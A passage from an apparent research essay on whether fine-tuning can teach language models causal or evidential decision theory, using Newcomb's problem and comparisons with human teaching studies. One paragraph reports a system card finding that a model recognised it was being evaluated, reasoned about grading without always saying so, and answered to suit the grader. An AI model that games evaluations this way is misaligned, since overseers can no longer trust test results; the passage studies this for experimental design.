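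Dhoot and colleagues think a small shift towards causal reasoning suits a cautious agent. An evidential agent that takes a gamble can treat this as evidence that its many copies are taking similar gambles. Many independent gambles carry much less risk per gamble, so the agent might stop being cautious. But the argument doesn't work for the formula they used, which values a thousand independent coin flips for $100 each at exactly a thousand times the value of one, or about $38,000. The agent would still prefer a sure $40 for each flip. At most, the argument is a reason to welcome the shift in models that learned the formula imperfectly. It doesn't explain why the shift happened.

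### Students who can be copied

Copying a language model removes the selection problem that the surveys of philosophers couldn't avoid. An experimenter can make identical copies of a model, assign them at random to training in CDT, EDT or something unrelated, and compare each with the original. The copies can't choose their training, drop out or talk to each other. Each new session also starts without any memory of the last one, so a model can't repeat its first answer to look consistent, as Greene and colleagues' participants may have done.

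A thousand answers from one fine-tuned model, like a thousand answers from one student, are limited evidence of what a kind of training does in general. Learning that requires several training runs on several different models. Dhoot and colleagues did something like this, with 12 versions of the character description on each of four models, and the results still differed a good deal between the Gemma and Qwen families.

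Experimenters can also run Newcomb's problem with a language model without lying about the predictor, which is hard to do with people. They can ask a copy of the model what it would choose, fill the opaque box according to its answer, then ask the model the same question. If the model answers consistently, the prediction will nearly always be right.

If the experimenter predicts the model's choice by first running it in an identical session, the model can't tell whether it is making the prediction or the final choice, which is the difficulty Neal raised about simulated people. If it gives each a 50% chance and wants to maximize the total payout, one-boxing is better on causal grounds by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500, so causal decision theory also recommends one-boxing. The experimenter could avoid this by basing the prediction on the model's answers to other questions, as the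 invented program in Shafir and Tversky's experiment supposedly did.

The biggest difference from a classroom is that the models already know much of the material. A course may give a student her first opinion on Newcomb's problem, but current models have trained on so much of the internet that they should already know the problem, the standard replies and probably the survey results. A model that scores 98% on the capability questions has little left to learn about what each theory recommends, so fine-tuning it would mostly test whether training can change which theory it follows. That question has fewer confounding factors than the one about students, but it leaves out much of what a real course does. A closer analogy would need a model whose developers had removed decision theory from its training data.

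A model may also recognise that it is being tested and answer to suit the grader. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 says that Mythos 5 was aware of being evaluated, and reasoned about how it would be graded, at significant rates, and didn't always put this into words. Awareness of grading increased during training and was lower in conditions that resembled ordinary use. Removing the word "Newcomb" from a problem therefore isn't enough, because a prisoner's dilemma with a table of points still looks like a test. An ordinary-looking task, such as dividing up work with another copy of the same model, would be better.

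The same model can answer as a helpful assistant, a typical philosopher or any character the prompt suggests. In one informal trial, Claude Fable 5 took both boxes when asked in the usual way and one box when told to disregard the consensus among philosophers. A student may also defer to experts in an exam, but she has only one set of opinions to act on afterwards, whereas a model in use might give either answer, depending on the prompt.

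### Would models repeat the human pattern?

In the human studies, teaching often changed what people said and sometimes what they did, but its effects carried over unevenly to new problems. There are decent reasons to expect the same of models. Fine-tuning usually makes particular responses more likely, so it is more like exam drilling than a lecture. The copies that put everything into the gamble when the menu was removed had been trained this way. Even without fine-tuning, the small models that Yamin and colleagues tested acted against their own stated probabilities, and several models in the similarity experiment could explain why similar agents should cooperate, then cooperated because of a coin toss. Cooper and colleagues also find that the best models still fall well short of full logical consistency in their beliefs and preferences on conceptual questions.

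However, a model has no habits or appetites like those that keep ethicists eating meat, and it loses nothing by taking only the opaque box and leaving the $1,000. Training also changes the same network that produces both its answers and its actions, so there is less reason than with people to expect them to differ. In some models, the cautious character described in training did carry over to decisions made through software tools. A similar description of someone who considers only the effects of her actions might likewise lead a model to apply CDT in such decisions.

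The result probably depends a lot on how the developer trains the model. Dhoot and colleagues found that statements about what the model is like worked better on all four models than instructions for particular situations, and that adding worked examples usually made things worse. This suggests that a model trained on "take both boxes when a predictor has already acted" would give the expected answer about boxes but change little in other situations, whereas one trained to regard itself as an agent that ignores mere correlations would be more likely to bluff its own copy in a negotiation. The Gemma models changed little over the first few million tokens (the word fragments that models process) and then changed sharply, so researchers who ran a short experiment could wrongly conclude that the disposition can't be taught.

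Lasting effects may be easier to produce in a model than in a person, since a model doesn't forget its training as time passes. But its developer can undo those effects with later training, perhaps unintentionally. The models trained for caution may be evidence of this, since they moved slightly away from EDT.

Training a model broadly in CDT will most likely give it a disposition that affects more than its exam answers but is less precise than the theory. The model might defect against its copies, as intended, but also against partners who will remember its choice in the next round, where CDT often recommends cooperating. An experimenter who tested only one-off games would count both kinds of defection as success.
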